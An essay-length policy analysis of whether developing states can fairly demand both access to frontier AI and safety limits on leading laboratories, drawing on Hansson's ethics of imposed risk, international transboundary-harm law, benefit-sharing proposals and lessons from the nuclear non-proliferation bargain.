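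The argument also applies much more strongly to sharing model weights than to hosted use, because the provider keeps control of a hosted model. Criminals can misuse hosted models too, but that is a reason to screen customers everywhere rather than exclude whole countries. The case for limits is therefore a reason against giving every government frontier weights or large unmonitored clusters, but it gives little reason to refuse a health ministry a subscription to a hosted model.

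The best argument for caution about releasing model weights is that a government can release them later but cannot take them back. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Advocates of access can answer that exclusion may also be hard to reverse, if countries that adopt AI late stay behind. That would be a serious loss, but countries have recovered from slow growth, while extinction would be permanent. The argument is stronger the more likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so it justifies withholding only the most dangerous models.

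Limits on frontier AI also risk concentrating power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. This argument defends a halt, under which nobody builds such a system, but not a policy that restricts everyone else while the leaders continue.

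Barnett and Scher's ratings count against stopping the spread of frontier AI while the leaders keep racing to build it. They consider a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and keeps it from adversaries. They rate the risk of misuse in this scenario as low, but the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high. For a coordinated halt, they rate authoritarian rule as a medium risk and the other three as low. These ratings are only judgements, but they come from people who favour strict limits, and they imply that stopping the spread of AI during a race deals only with misuse.

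It is also fair to ask who is proposing the limits. Barnett and Scher wrote for the American national security community, and one of their research questions is how to concentrate more AI development in the United States. Pilz and his co-authors worked at American and British institutions. None of this shows that they are wrong, and the draft treaty would give up the American lead, a drawback its drafters acknowledge. But people who already have good hospitals and the best models may underestimate how much a long delay would harm those who have neither. The government of Bangladesh could accept that spread is dangerous and still insist that limits begin with the leading laboratories, where Pilz and his co-authors expect most new dangers to appear first.

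## The case that both demands rest on one principle of fairness

A government that asks for frontier AI while insisting that limits begin with the leading laboratories may be basing both demands on the principle that people who expose others to a danger owe them protection from it and a fair share of the benefits that come with it. It may also simply be bargaining for whatever it can get.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) gives a precise version of this idea in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) not to be exposed to risk by others. Exposure is permissible only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He had factories, cars and chemicals in mind, so applying his view to AI extends it.

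### From a right against risk to a share of the benefit

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reaches the criterion by showing where simpler rules fail. He begins with the usual rule in risk analysis, which permits a risk whenever the total benefits exceed the total risks. This rule ignores how benefits and risks are distributed. Suppose a polluting factory makes Sweden as a whole better off, but the people who live beside it carry the whole health risk and receive only a small part of the gain. Similarly, a frontier AI model might do the world more good than harm while a farmer in Malawi bears some of the danger and receives almost none of the good.

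One could instead require that every person who bears a risk gain more from it than she stands to lose. That would protect the farmer, but it would also forbid most ordinary activities. If Hansson and a stranger both drive in Stockholm, each endangers the other without benefiting him, so each could stop the other from driving. Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same result, which Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

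He escapes the stalemate by judging whole systems of risk instead of single acts. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory whose products you never buy, while its customers live near the factory that makes the products you do buy. His rule is therefore that the system must work to each person's advantage.

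Even this criterion permits too much. Hansson imagines a society in which an upper class lives in safety while a lower class does the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. He thinks the workers can still object, even though the system benefits them, because they have a right to a fair share of what it produces. The final criterion therefore includes the word "equitable".

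### Why a share is necessary but not enough

People in developing states bear the risk from frontier development whether or not they use the models. If they gain nothing from the system, developers may not expose them to that risk, however large the benefits elsewhere. A government that asks for a share of the benefits is therefore asking developers to meet a condition for imposing the risk.

But a share may be far too small. Suppose, for illustration, that frontier development carries a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone. A country of 50 million people would then face 50,000 expected deaths a year, and a few dozen training places would not come close to making up for that. Expected deaths are also an incomplete measure of this risk. Hansson points out that minimising them makes sense for road accidents because there are enough accidents for chance to even out, which is not true of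 nuclear war.

The share may also be large enough but unfair, or the risk may be higher than necessary. If a laboratory could make its work much safer at little cost and chose not to, compensating the people it endangered would not seem to be enough. This is why developing states have to demand safety as well as access.

The principle supports somewhat less than the Group of 77 asked for in May. Hansson's system lets people exchange one kind of good for another, so developers could provide what they owe as money, vaccines or cheap hosted models. Under his criterion, developing states have a claim to a fair share of the benefit but not to any particular model. A halt would also meet the criterion, because developers would then not impose the risk at all.

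A defender of the laboratories can ask what "advantage" is being measured against. Compared with a world that never had frontier AI, the farmer in Malawi may already be slightly ahead, through a better weather forecast or a cheaper medicine. But the lower class Hansson describes was also slightly ahead, and he thought its position unfair. He also requires whoever imposes a risk to give sufficient reasons for exposing each particular individual to it, not just to show that the risk is acceptable in general. That would be hard to do for the farmer when nobody can state the probability of a catastrophe with any confidence.

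Hansson's right belongs to individuals, so treating states as its holders raises a more awkward problem. A government could take its share as a computing cluster for the security police, which would expose its citizens to a new risk at home as well as the one from abroad. A minister who relies on the principle therefore has a better argument for clinics and schools than for a prestigious national cluster.

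### What international law adds

International law has a rule that resembles the objection to imposed risk. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, recognises a state's right to exploit its own resources. It also makes the state responsible for ensuring that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states.

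The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out more detailed rules in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). These cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another country, including those with only a small chance of causing a disaster. The state where the activity takes place, the "state of origin", must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must require authorisation for the activity, ensure that the danger is assessed, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. The care required increases with the danger, but a state that takes proper care does not breach its duty merely because an accident happens.

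The consultations should aim for an equitable balance of interests, and Article 10 lists factors to weigh. The right-hand column below applies these factors to frontier AI, which the Commission did not discuss.

| Factor in Article 10 | Possible application to frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Degree of risk, and the means of preventing or repairing the harm | No reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous systems, and nobody could repair an extinction |
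| Advantages of the activity for the state of origin, against the potential harm to the other state | Gains to the United States or China would count against losses in, say, Barbados |
| Risk to the environment, and the means of preventing or repairing damage | Pollution from data centres near a border |
| Willingness of the states to contribute to the cost of prevention | A developing state could offer inspectors or incident reports |
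| Economic viability, given the cost of prevention and the alternatives | Narrower models might do some of the same work |
| Standards that the affected state applies to comparable activities | A state with no AI safety rules would have a weaker case |

Article 10 takes into account the activity's advantages for the state of origin but does not entitle the affected state to any of them. The affected state also has no veto. If consultations fail, the state of origin may go ahead, provided it considers the other state's interests. The articles therefore offer some support for the objection to risk but none for the demand for access, which has to rest on the moral argument.

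None of this binds states as a treaty would, and the Rio Declaration is not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's work on the articles, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly only "took note" of them. But the International Court of Justice treats the duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, including the United States and China. The Court applied this duty to a pulp mill in Uruguay in 2010 and to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion in 2025.

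It is unclear how far the duty extends to AI. The courts developed the customary rule for environmental damage, and the Commission limited its articles to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". According to its commentary, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war. By analogy, they might cover a runaway system that wrecked a foreign power grid, though one could object that training a model is not a physical hazard as storing explosives is. They probably would not cover a criminal who used a published model to empty foreign bank accounts. Like the moral argument, the law therefore fits risk from development better than risk from spread.

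Human rights law offers another route. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states must protect the right to life against threats of any origin, and that this duty extends to people abroad who are endangered by AI developed on the state's territory. It relies partly on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people outside their borders. This reasoning is not limited to physical hazards, but the countries that matter most are hard to bring before a court. The United States has never ratified the convention that the Inter-American Court enforces, and China has not ratified the main global treaty on civil and political rights.

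Prevention also leaves open who pays when it fails. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars and institutions have focused much less on compensation for cross-border AI harm than on identifying and preventing it beforehand. She outlines a global system of compensation and accountability, but concedes that rivalry between the major powers is an obstacle.

Company law does not fill the gap, although one developer has accepted a duty that sounds much like Hansson's. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That description covers the farmer in Malawi, but the company is incorporated in Delaware, where only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance.

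### Whether taking the benefit gives up the complaint

The claim that asking for benefits forfeits the right to object has the longest philosophical history of the three charges of inconsistency. Robert Nozick discussed a version of it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it, one day each, with music and stories, and you enjoy listening from your window. Nozick thought you do not owe them a day's work when your turn comes, because people cannot give you a benefit you did not ask for and then demand something in return. If he is right, a country does not take on obligations merely because its people benefit from medicines that someone else discovered with AI.

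But developing states do ask for access to frontier AI. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons distinguished receiving a benefit from accepting it. You accept a benefit if you try to get it and succeed, or if you take it willingly and knowingly. Acceptance can create an obligation to do your part in the cooperative scheme that produced the benefit. A health ministry that lobbies for a model and signs a contract has clearly accepted a benefit, so it cannot rely on Nozick's argument.

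Simmons's obligation is to carry a fair share of a scheme's burdens. For a customer such as the ministry, that plausibly means paying the bill, guarding the passwords and stopping staff from misusing the model. The obligation does not permit the supplier to take whatever risks it likes with the customer's population. Developing states might have less reason to complain about the risks that safety rules allowed if they had helped to write those rules and then accepted access under them, as they would in a treaty that traded access for safeguards.

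Buying access also does not amount to consent when refusing would not remove the danger. David Hume made this point in 1748 against the idea that people consent to their government by staying in the country. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by declining to jump into the sea. A state that refused AI would still face the risk of an accident in a foreign laboratory, so buying access shows only that it would rather face that risk with a diagnostic tool than without one.

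A state that takes its own copy of a dangerous model's weights cannot use Hume's argument to excuse itself, since it could have declined the copy. By accepting, it becomes responsible for what happens to that copy.

A critic might also invoke "clean hands", the legal maxim that people who bring a complaint to court should not be guilty of similar conduct themselves. In 1937 the Netherlands complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice about a Belgian canal lock fed by water from the Meuse. The Court found it hard to accept the complaint because the Dutch had already built a similar lock. Lawyers still dispute whether clean hands is a general rule of international law, but the idea has some moral force. It counts against a government that builds frontier models carelessly while criticising others for doing so, and against one that wants unguarded model weights for itself but not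 for its neighbours. Most members of the Group of 77 have done nothing comparable. Even if a government loses its standing to complain, its citizens keep their right not to bear the risk.

### Which forms of access everyone could demand

An example with invented figures helps show which demands fairness supports. There are 100 states, and each gains 1 unit from holding its own copy of a model's weights. The added danger from each copy takes 0.02 units from every state, including the holder. Hosted access, which the provider controls, gives a state 0.8 units, but the added danger from each state's use takes only 0.002 units from every state.

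| Illustrative case | Gain to the state | Cost to the state | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone holds the weights | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| It holds nothing while one other state holds the weights | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| All 100 states hold the weights | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| All 100 states have hosted access | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| It has no access while the other 99 have hosted access | 0 | 0.198 | −0.198 |

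A state gains 0.98 by taking a copy, whatever the others do. But if they all reason this way, each ends up at minus 1, worse off than if nobody had the model. A state that demands its own copy on grounds of equality has to grant the same claim to the other 99, which makes the claim self-defeating.

This does not vindicate the states that already hold copies. The first copy gives its holder 0.98 but leaves the other 99 states worse off by 1.98 in total, so the world as a whole loses. If the holder offers those states nothing, it fails both Hansson's test and the cruder test that compares total benefits with total risks.

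Hosted access meets the fairness principle because every state can have it and all of them come out ahead, so a state can demand it without asking for special treatment. A state that is left out has a real grievance, since it bears the danger from 99 users and gets nothing in return. A provider that can cut off customers at will can put any state in that position, so a fair arrangement would need some guarantee of supply.

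The general test is whether the harm each holder's access does to every state, multiplied by the number of states with an equal claim, is smaller than the gain to each holder. With 100 states and a gain of 1, a copy of the weights passes only if it does each state less than 0.01 of harm. If each copy did 0.001 of harm, all 100 states could hold one and each would net 0.9, which is better than hosting. Whether a state can fairly demand weights therefore depends on the model, and a weak or old one might easily qualify.

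Now suppose five states already hold copies of the dangerous model and will not give them up. Each of them nets 0.9, and the other 95 each lose 0.1. If the 95 get hosted access, they each rise to 0.51, while the five each fall to 0.71 because of the extra danger. If each of the 95 then paid a fee of 0.01, shared equally among the five, the five would return to 0.9 and the 95 would have 0.5 each. Every state would be at least as well off as before hosted access, but Hansson would still ask whether 0.9 for some and 0.5 for others is a fair division.

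The figures so far leave out the risk from development. Suppose this risk lowers every state's net benefit by 0.7, no matter which states have access. If all 100 states have hosted access, each then nets minus 0.1, so the system fails Hansson's test. But a state that refused access on its own would fall to about minus 0.9. It should therefore take the access and keep objecting that its best option still leaves it worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

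The example adds up harms as though they were steady losses, which suits fraud better than a single catastrophe. Nobody knows the real values, and the harm from a hosted model with poor safeguards could be far greater than 0.002.

### Whether customers in developing states fund the race

Someone might accept all this and still say that customers in developing states are paying for the danger they complain about. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 above $11.5 billion and OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion. How much of this revenue comes from developing states?

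India is the best test because it has so many users. It accounted for 16% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but less than 1% of in-app spending, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads* puts the share of downloads at about one in five and describes low spending and free offers. By November 2026 India was ChatGPT's largest market by weekly users, but OpenAI's managing director there said the challenge was to turn them into paying subscribers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). These figures leave out most business contracts, so they do not cover everything Indian customers pay.

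Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between use and payment. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of the company's Claude models came from outside the United States in September 2025, and that use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore, all rich countries, than in the United States. Yet only about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from abroad, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and subscriptions of all kinds brought in less than 20%.

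If developing states supplied a third of Anthropic's foreign revenue, they would account for roughly 11% of its total revenue, or about $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That share is probably an overestimate, given how much Europe, Japan and South Korea can spend. Investors put $65 billion into the company in one funding round that May, according to INDmoney. A boycott by every developing state would hurt Anthropic, but it seems unlikely to stop the next training run.

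That share could grow. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that user numbers are rising fastest, in relative terms, in Africa, Asia and countries with lower levels of human development. Free users can also bring in money through advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertisers in India, the Middle East and North Africa could now buy ChatGPT advertisements directly. Advertising was then bringing in $1 billion a year worldwide, at most 2.5% of the company's revenue. Free users may contribute more by giving investors a reason to expect future profits, which revenue figures don't measure.

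Even if developing states supplied a large share of AI developers' revenue, they could still object to the risks, just as airline passengers can demand safe aircraft although their fares keep the airline in business. A large share would make these states more responsible for what their money pays for, but it would also give them more bargaining power over safety.

The objection is strongest against states that invest in frontier AI companies. INDmoney lists Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX among the investors in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round of February 2026. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both belong to the Group of 77. Their governments can still object to the risks of frontier development, but other members could reasonably ask what those investors have done to reduce those risks.

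## The case for trading access for safeguards

On Hansson's criterion, developers already owe poor countries a fair share of the benefits of AI. Many practical proposals instead offer access in exchange for safeguards. A state receives chips, models or money in return for promising to guard what it receives, to keep dangerous systems from spreading or to let inspectors in. If the trade worked, meeting a government's demand for access would also help to meet its demand for safety, because states would adopt safeguards to get access.

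The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe outlined one such trade, "Chips for Peace", in 2024. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI benefits strategically, countries in his proposed coalition would regulate frontier AI at home, keep high-risk systems from spreading, and share benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

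### Chips, models or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sorts the possible benefits by the stage of production they come from. A state can receive the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, algorithms and trained people. It can receive access to finished systems, as a hosted service or as open weights. Or it can receive a share of the financial proceeds, from company profits or from taxes on them.

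Resources do the most to help a country develop and regulate AI in line with its own needs, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. They are also the hardest to share safely, since a state with enough chips could train a dangerous model of its own. Access is easier to arrange, but price is an obstacle. In January 2025, a year's subscription to ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Subsidies have been tiny. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the American export-credit agency approved only about $8 million to help poorer countries buy American AI.

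Money doesn't directly give anyone a new capability, and a government can spend it on clinics instead of software. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, would have AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. But money gives the recipient no say over the technology, and rich countries have a poor record of sending it. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

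Dennis and colleagues think sharing could raise risk enough to outweigh its benefits. It could make misuse more likely and add competitors at the frontier, and a developer under competitive pressure may skip safety tests. Technology that narrows the gap between a leading and a lagging country might also draw the lagging country into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Sharing can also have the opposite effect and discourage racing, because a country that expects a share of the winnings loses less by coming second. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the leader shares. Money and chips both make losing less harmful, but chips also improve the lagging country's chances of winning, while money does little to improve them.

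For these reasons Dennis and colleagues would start with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for health, farming and public services. It makes sense to give these to developing states, but it is awkward to bargain with them. A crop-disease detector, for example, needs no safeguards of its own, so a supplier who wanted safety promises in exchange would have to threaten to withhold a harmless tool from farmers.

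In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) define benefit sharing as fair distribution "under conditions of safety". Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what recipient countries need before sharing can work. Adan and colleagues treat preventing the spread of dangerous systems as part of benefit sharing, whereas Dennis and colleagues treat that spread as a risk of sharing.

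*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) presents more concrete ideas from a workshop connected with the framework. ("Global Majority" is another name for the developing world.) The ideas included public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payment system, patent pools like those that widened access to medicines, and a review, led by developing countries, of the harms and benefits of AI already in use. The participants also wanted the countries at India's AI summit in February 2026 to commit to open-weight models. That commitment conflicts with non-proliferation once an open model is dangerous, and under the workshop's proposals nobody is responsible for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

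### What the supplier wants

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing. Some people want economic growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to control their own technology. Leading AI states may also share to get something back, and this motive makes a trade possible.

Safety standards face a collective action problem. Every state is safer if all of them follow the rules, but each may gain by leaving the burden to others. Making access conditional on joining gives states a reason to take part. The leading state might also want other things in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering benefits to rivals and allies to secure the American lead, so that the United States could slow down and do more safety work. The paper distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which changes the balance between giver and receiver, and argues that a state asked to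 give up its own frontier programme would probably insist on a share of power.

Critics of benefit sharing expect it to strengthen the already powerful. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) compare it to foreign aid as a tool of rivalry between the United States and China, and warn that an approach designed around American interests would reinforce American hegemony. They point to global health, where poor countries share genetic resources, such as virus samples, but usually don't get the vaccines and other products researchers make with them.

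Dennis and colleagues describe how such a deal could become coercive. A leading state could impose new controls on technology that other countries would have received through ordinary trade, then offer to relax them as a "benefit". One test of whether a bargain is about safety or loyalty is whether a country that accepted every safeguard could still buy from the supplier's rival. The reported American letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps would fail that test.

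A poor country could still gain from a deal that also made the United States stronger. If the United States will be dominant either way, Kenya might reasonably prefer to get subsidised models too. But such a deal would do little to address Kenya's complaint that others decide what risks it faces.

### A joint agency's dilemma

An international body could share the technology to avoid the influence of any single supplier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies somewhat like Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries. It would buy or develop advanced models, adapt them for people whom private firms neglect, and set fair prices. It could also reserve its technology for countries that joined a safety regime.

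Such a body could do much good only by putting powerful AI within reach of many countries, but to be safe it would have to hold back the most powerful systems, because these are general-purpose and may spread easily. Ho and colleagues think this problem is worst when the body tries to protect its members. A model that can find and repair flaws in one country's power grid could also help someone attack another's.

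They recommend a clear mandate, members who understand the dangers, and tight restrictions on where model weights can go. Hosting the models centrally would also help, though it would create a single, very attractive target for thieves. These measures do not settle which members may use the restricted functions. The dilemma matters less for basic needs, since a model that answers a midwife's questions does not need strong hacking abilities.

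The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had a similar problem. It helps countries develop nuclear power and inspects them to prevent military use. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds it unclear which task takes priority and reports that conflicting goals have sometimes slowed the adoption of better inspection tools. Splitting these tasks between separate agencies could avoid the conflict, but the inspectors would then have nothing to offer in return for cooperation.

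### The nuclear bargain

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in 1953, and governments founded the IAEA four years later. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) says the agency was meant to reduce countries' incentives to seek nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange more explicit. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) calls it a system of rewards and benefits for states that forgo the bomb.

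Three of the treaty's articles contain most of the bargain:

- Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounts that show whether they have diverted nuclear material to weapons.
- Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and obliges those that can to help others develop it, with regard for the needs of developing areas.
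- Article VI commits all parties, including those with the bomb, to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

Inspectors check compliance with Article III, but nobody inspects whether the nuclear powers meet their obligations under Articles IV and VI. The United States and Russia hold far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, yet none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for AI, has a similar weakness. It caps training compute, but its article on benefits only obliges states to "collaborate in good-faith" on ways to distribute them.

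India's nuclear test exposed the weakness of the earlier, looser arrangement. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor, and the United States sold heavy water to run it. Both relied on India's promise of peaceful use, without inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test is weak evidence about how well Article III works. But it shows that a promise without inspections gives suppliers little protection when the recipient keeps equipment and expertise that they cannot take back.

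The rewards were also less closely tied to good behaviour than the treaty suggests. Between 1997 and 2007, some IAEA technical assistance went to countries outside the treaty, according to tables in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) examines why governments signed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between 1950 and 2000, and finds that suppliers mainly helped their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies. Concern about proliferation explained very little. If AI suppliers behave the same way, a careful country with little strategic importance may get less access than a careless ally.

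### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Researchers disagree about whether this help made nuclear weapons more common. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared the civilian agreements countries had signed with their later weapons activity. Countries that received help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. This held even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper, and so more tempting to a government facing a military threat.

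Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own technical assistance, which is available to more countries than any single government's aid. They found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that produce and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is a problem for the idea of a joint agency, because the IAEA was supplying the aid while inspecting for misuse.

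Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked the narrower question of whether countries with nuclear power reactors were more likely to start weapons programmes. He used yearly records for each country from 1954 to 2000. The last column below shows his percentages multiplied by his numbers of observations.

| Situation in a given year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number of starts |
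|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Whether countries with nuclear energy programmes start weapons programmes more often than others depends on how an energy programme is defined. Countries with a working reactor started them slightly less often, but counting reactors under construction makes the rate more than twice as high. Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of energy programmes with different controls for wealth, industry and politics. Energy programmes were associated with less weapons activity in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of the nine.

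These results rest on very few cases, as Miller acknowledges. When he dropped Iran, whose energy programme was dormant when it began seeking weapons, the apparent effect under the broader definition shrank and was no longer close to significant. The success rates also depend on how North Korea is classified. Four of the nine countries that pursued a bomb alongside an energy programme succeeded (about 44%), compared with three of the eight that had no such programme (about 38%). If North Korea moves from the second group to the first, the rates become 50% and about 29%.

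Miller's explanation is more useful for AI than his averages. A nuclear energy programme gives a country more technical ability, but it also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. It also makes the government more vulnerable to sanctions, which can cut off the fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear energy programmes and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wanted a secret bomb often did better without an energy programme, as Israel and North Korea did.

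The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different kinds of help. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. They could keep whatever training they received without relying on foreign fuel. Together, the three studies suggest that help is safer when the recipient needs continuing supplies and others can see what it does with them. But a country already interested in weapons may seek civilian help, and statistical controls cannot fully rule that out.

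Foreign training does not always add to a country's abilities. Hymans (2011) argues from the history of Yugoslavia that foreign cooperation can weaken a weapons effort, partly because it gives talented scientists a way to leave. A government that sends its best AI engineers abroad for training may lose some of them in the same way.

### Where AI differs

Hosted access gives the supplier continuing leverage, as reactor fuel does, because the customer has to keep coming back. A supplier that hands over model weights loses that leverage on delivery. Competitors can still partly copy a hosted model by training an imitation on its answers, a problem that Ho and colleagues also raise.

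Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they treat eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Counting chips is less informative because the same chips can forecast rain or train a model to write malicious software. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Future chips might contain built-in controls, although this needs more research. Both methods would work better for large training runs than for the use of a stolen model, which requires only a few chips.

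An AI bargain copied from the nuclear one might also lead to inspections in the wrong countries. Most of the risk from development comes from the United States and China, so safeguards in Kenya or Bangladesh would reduce only the risk from spread. To answer developing states' complaint about imposed risk, the leading countries would have to accept obligations too, such as allowing outside tests during training and sharing the results with recipient governments. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single negotiated roadmap on AI risks and unequal benefits, with a common testing framework for frontier models and minimum disclosure rules. If risks and benefits stay in one negotiation, developing states can refuse to settle one without the other.

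Access to AI is harder for governments to promise than nuclear fuel was, because companies own the leading models. Private firms built many reactors, but governments controlled most of the enriched fuel in the early decades of nuclear power. The US government can forbid an AI company to serve a country, but it would need a law, a contract or a subsidy to make the company keep serving one at a loss.

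A promise not to train frontier models is worth little today from a country like Malawi, which cannot train one. Sweden's decision to renounce nuclear weapons was worth something to others because it had seriously considered acquiring them. Malawi's promise will be worth more if training keeps getting cheaper, which gives suppliers a reason to secure such promises early. Meanwhile, a small state could trade other help for access, such as stopping smugglers from moving restricted chips through its ports, reporting incidents, testing models in local languages, or providing electricity and land for data centres.

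Wiaterek and Snoeij see India as a possible champion for other developing countries because technology companies want its market. Indian users bring in little revenue so far, so India's leverage depends on what companies expect them to spend later. India might also put a good deal for itself ahead of other countries' interests. A system based on trade will tend to favour countries with bargaining power, such as India or the United Arab Emirates, over Malawi, which has a stronger claim in fairness because it needs help more and has done less to create the danger.

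Some safeguards place little or no net burden on the recipient. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that spending on safety and security helps emerging economies adopt AI. A ministry that learns to protect its computer systems benefits even if the supplier breaks its side of the deal.

### Whether a supplier can bind itself

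Recipients have reason to worry that suppliers will break deals. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities. India refused them, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States could argue that India had abused earlier help, while India could argue that the United States had rewritten the contract on its own.

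Companies also change their commitments. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The cut-off of foreign users in June 2026 showed that people who rely on a hosted model can lose access to it.

A supplier that makes its customers less vulnerable to a cut-off can ask them for stricter safeguards, though it gives up some of its power to threaten them. Suppose access is worth *b* to a country if it continues, and a cut-off would leave the country worse off by *d* than if it had never come to depend on the service. If the chance of a cut-off is *q*, the country should accept safeguards if their burden on it is at most (1 − *q*)*b* − *qd*. If, for illustration, *b* is 10, *d* is 20 and *q* is 20%, the limit is 4. If a backup service reduces *d* to 5, the limit rises to 7.

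T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tanks that advise the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible". It recommends binding access rights, clauses that guarantee continuity, and infrastructure that several parties own or govern together. A continuity clause could require notice before any cut-off, let an independent panel decide whether a customer had broken the rules, and keep hospitals connected during the dispute. The clause would still need to be backed by a court or a penalty that the supplier took seriously.

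In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up making nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes the agreement as the first to meet the "Gold Standard" for such deals. The Emirates, which had other options, also secured the right to seek new terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal. A poorer country with one possible supplier would struggle to get that clause.

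Countries could instead keep a reserve in case they lose access. The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for political reasons, and Ho and colleagues mention it as a precedent. An AI version might combine a regional pool of chips with a stored model that members could run if their provider cut them off. The model would have to be safe enough for members to hold, so it would probably be older and weaker than the service it replaced. It could keep a clinic's assistant running, but it might not protect against an attacker using a current model.

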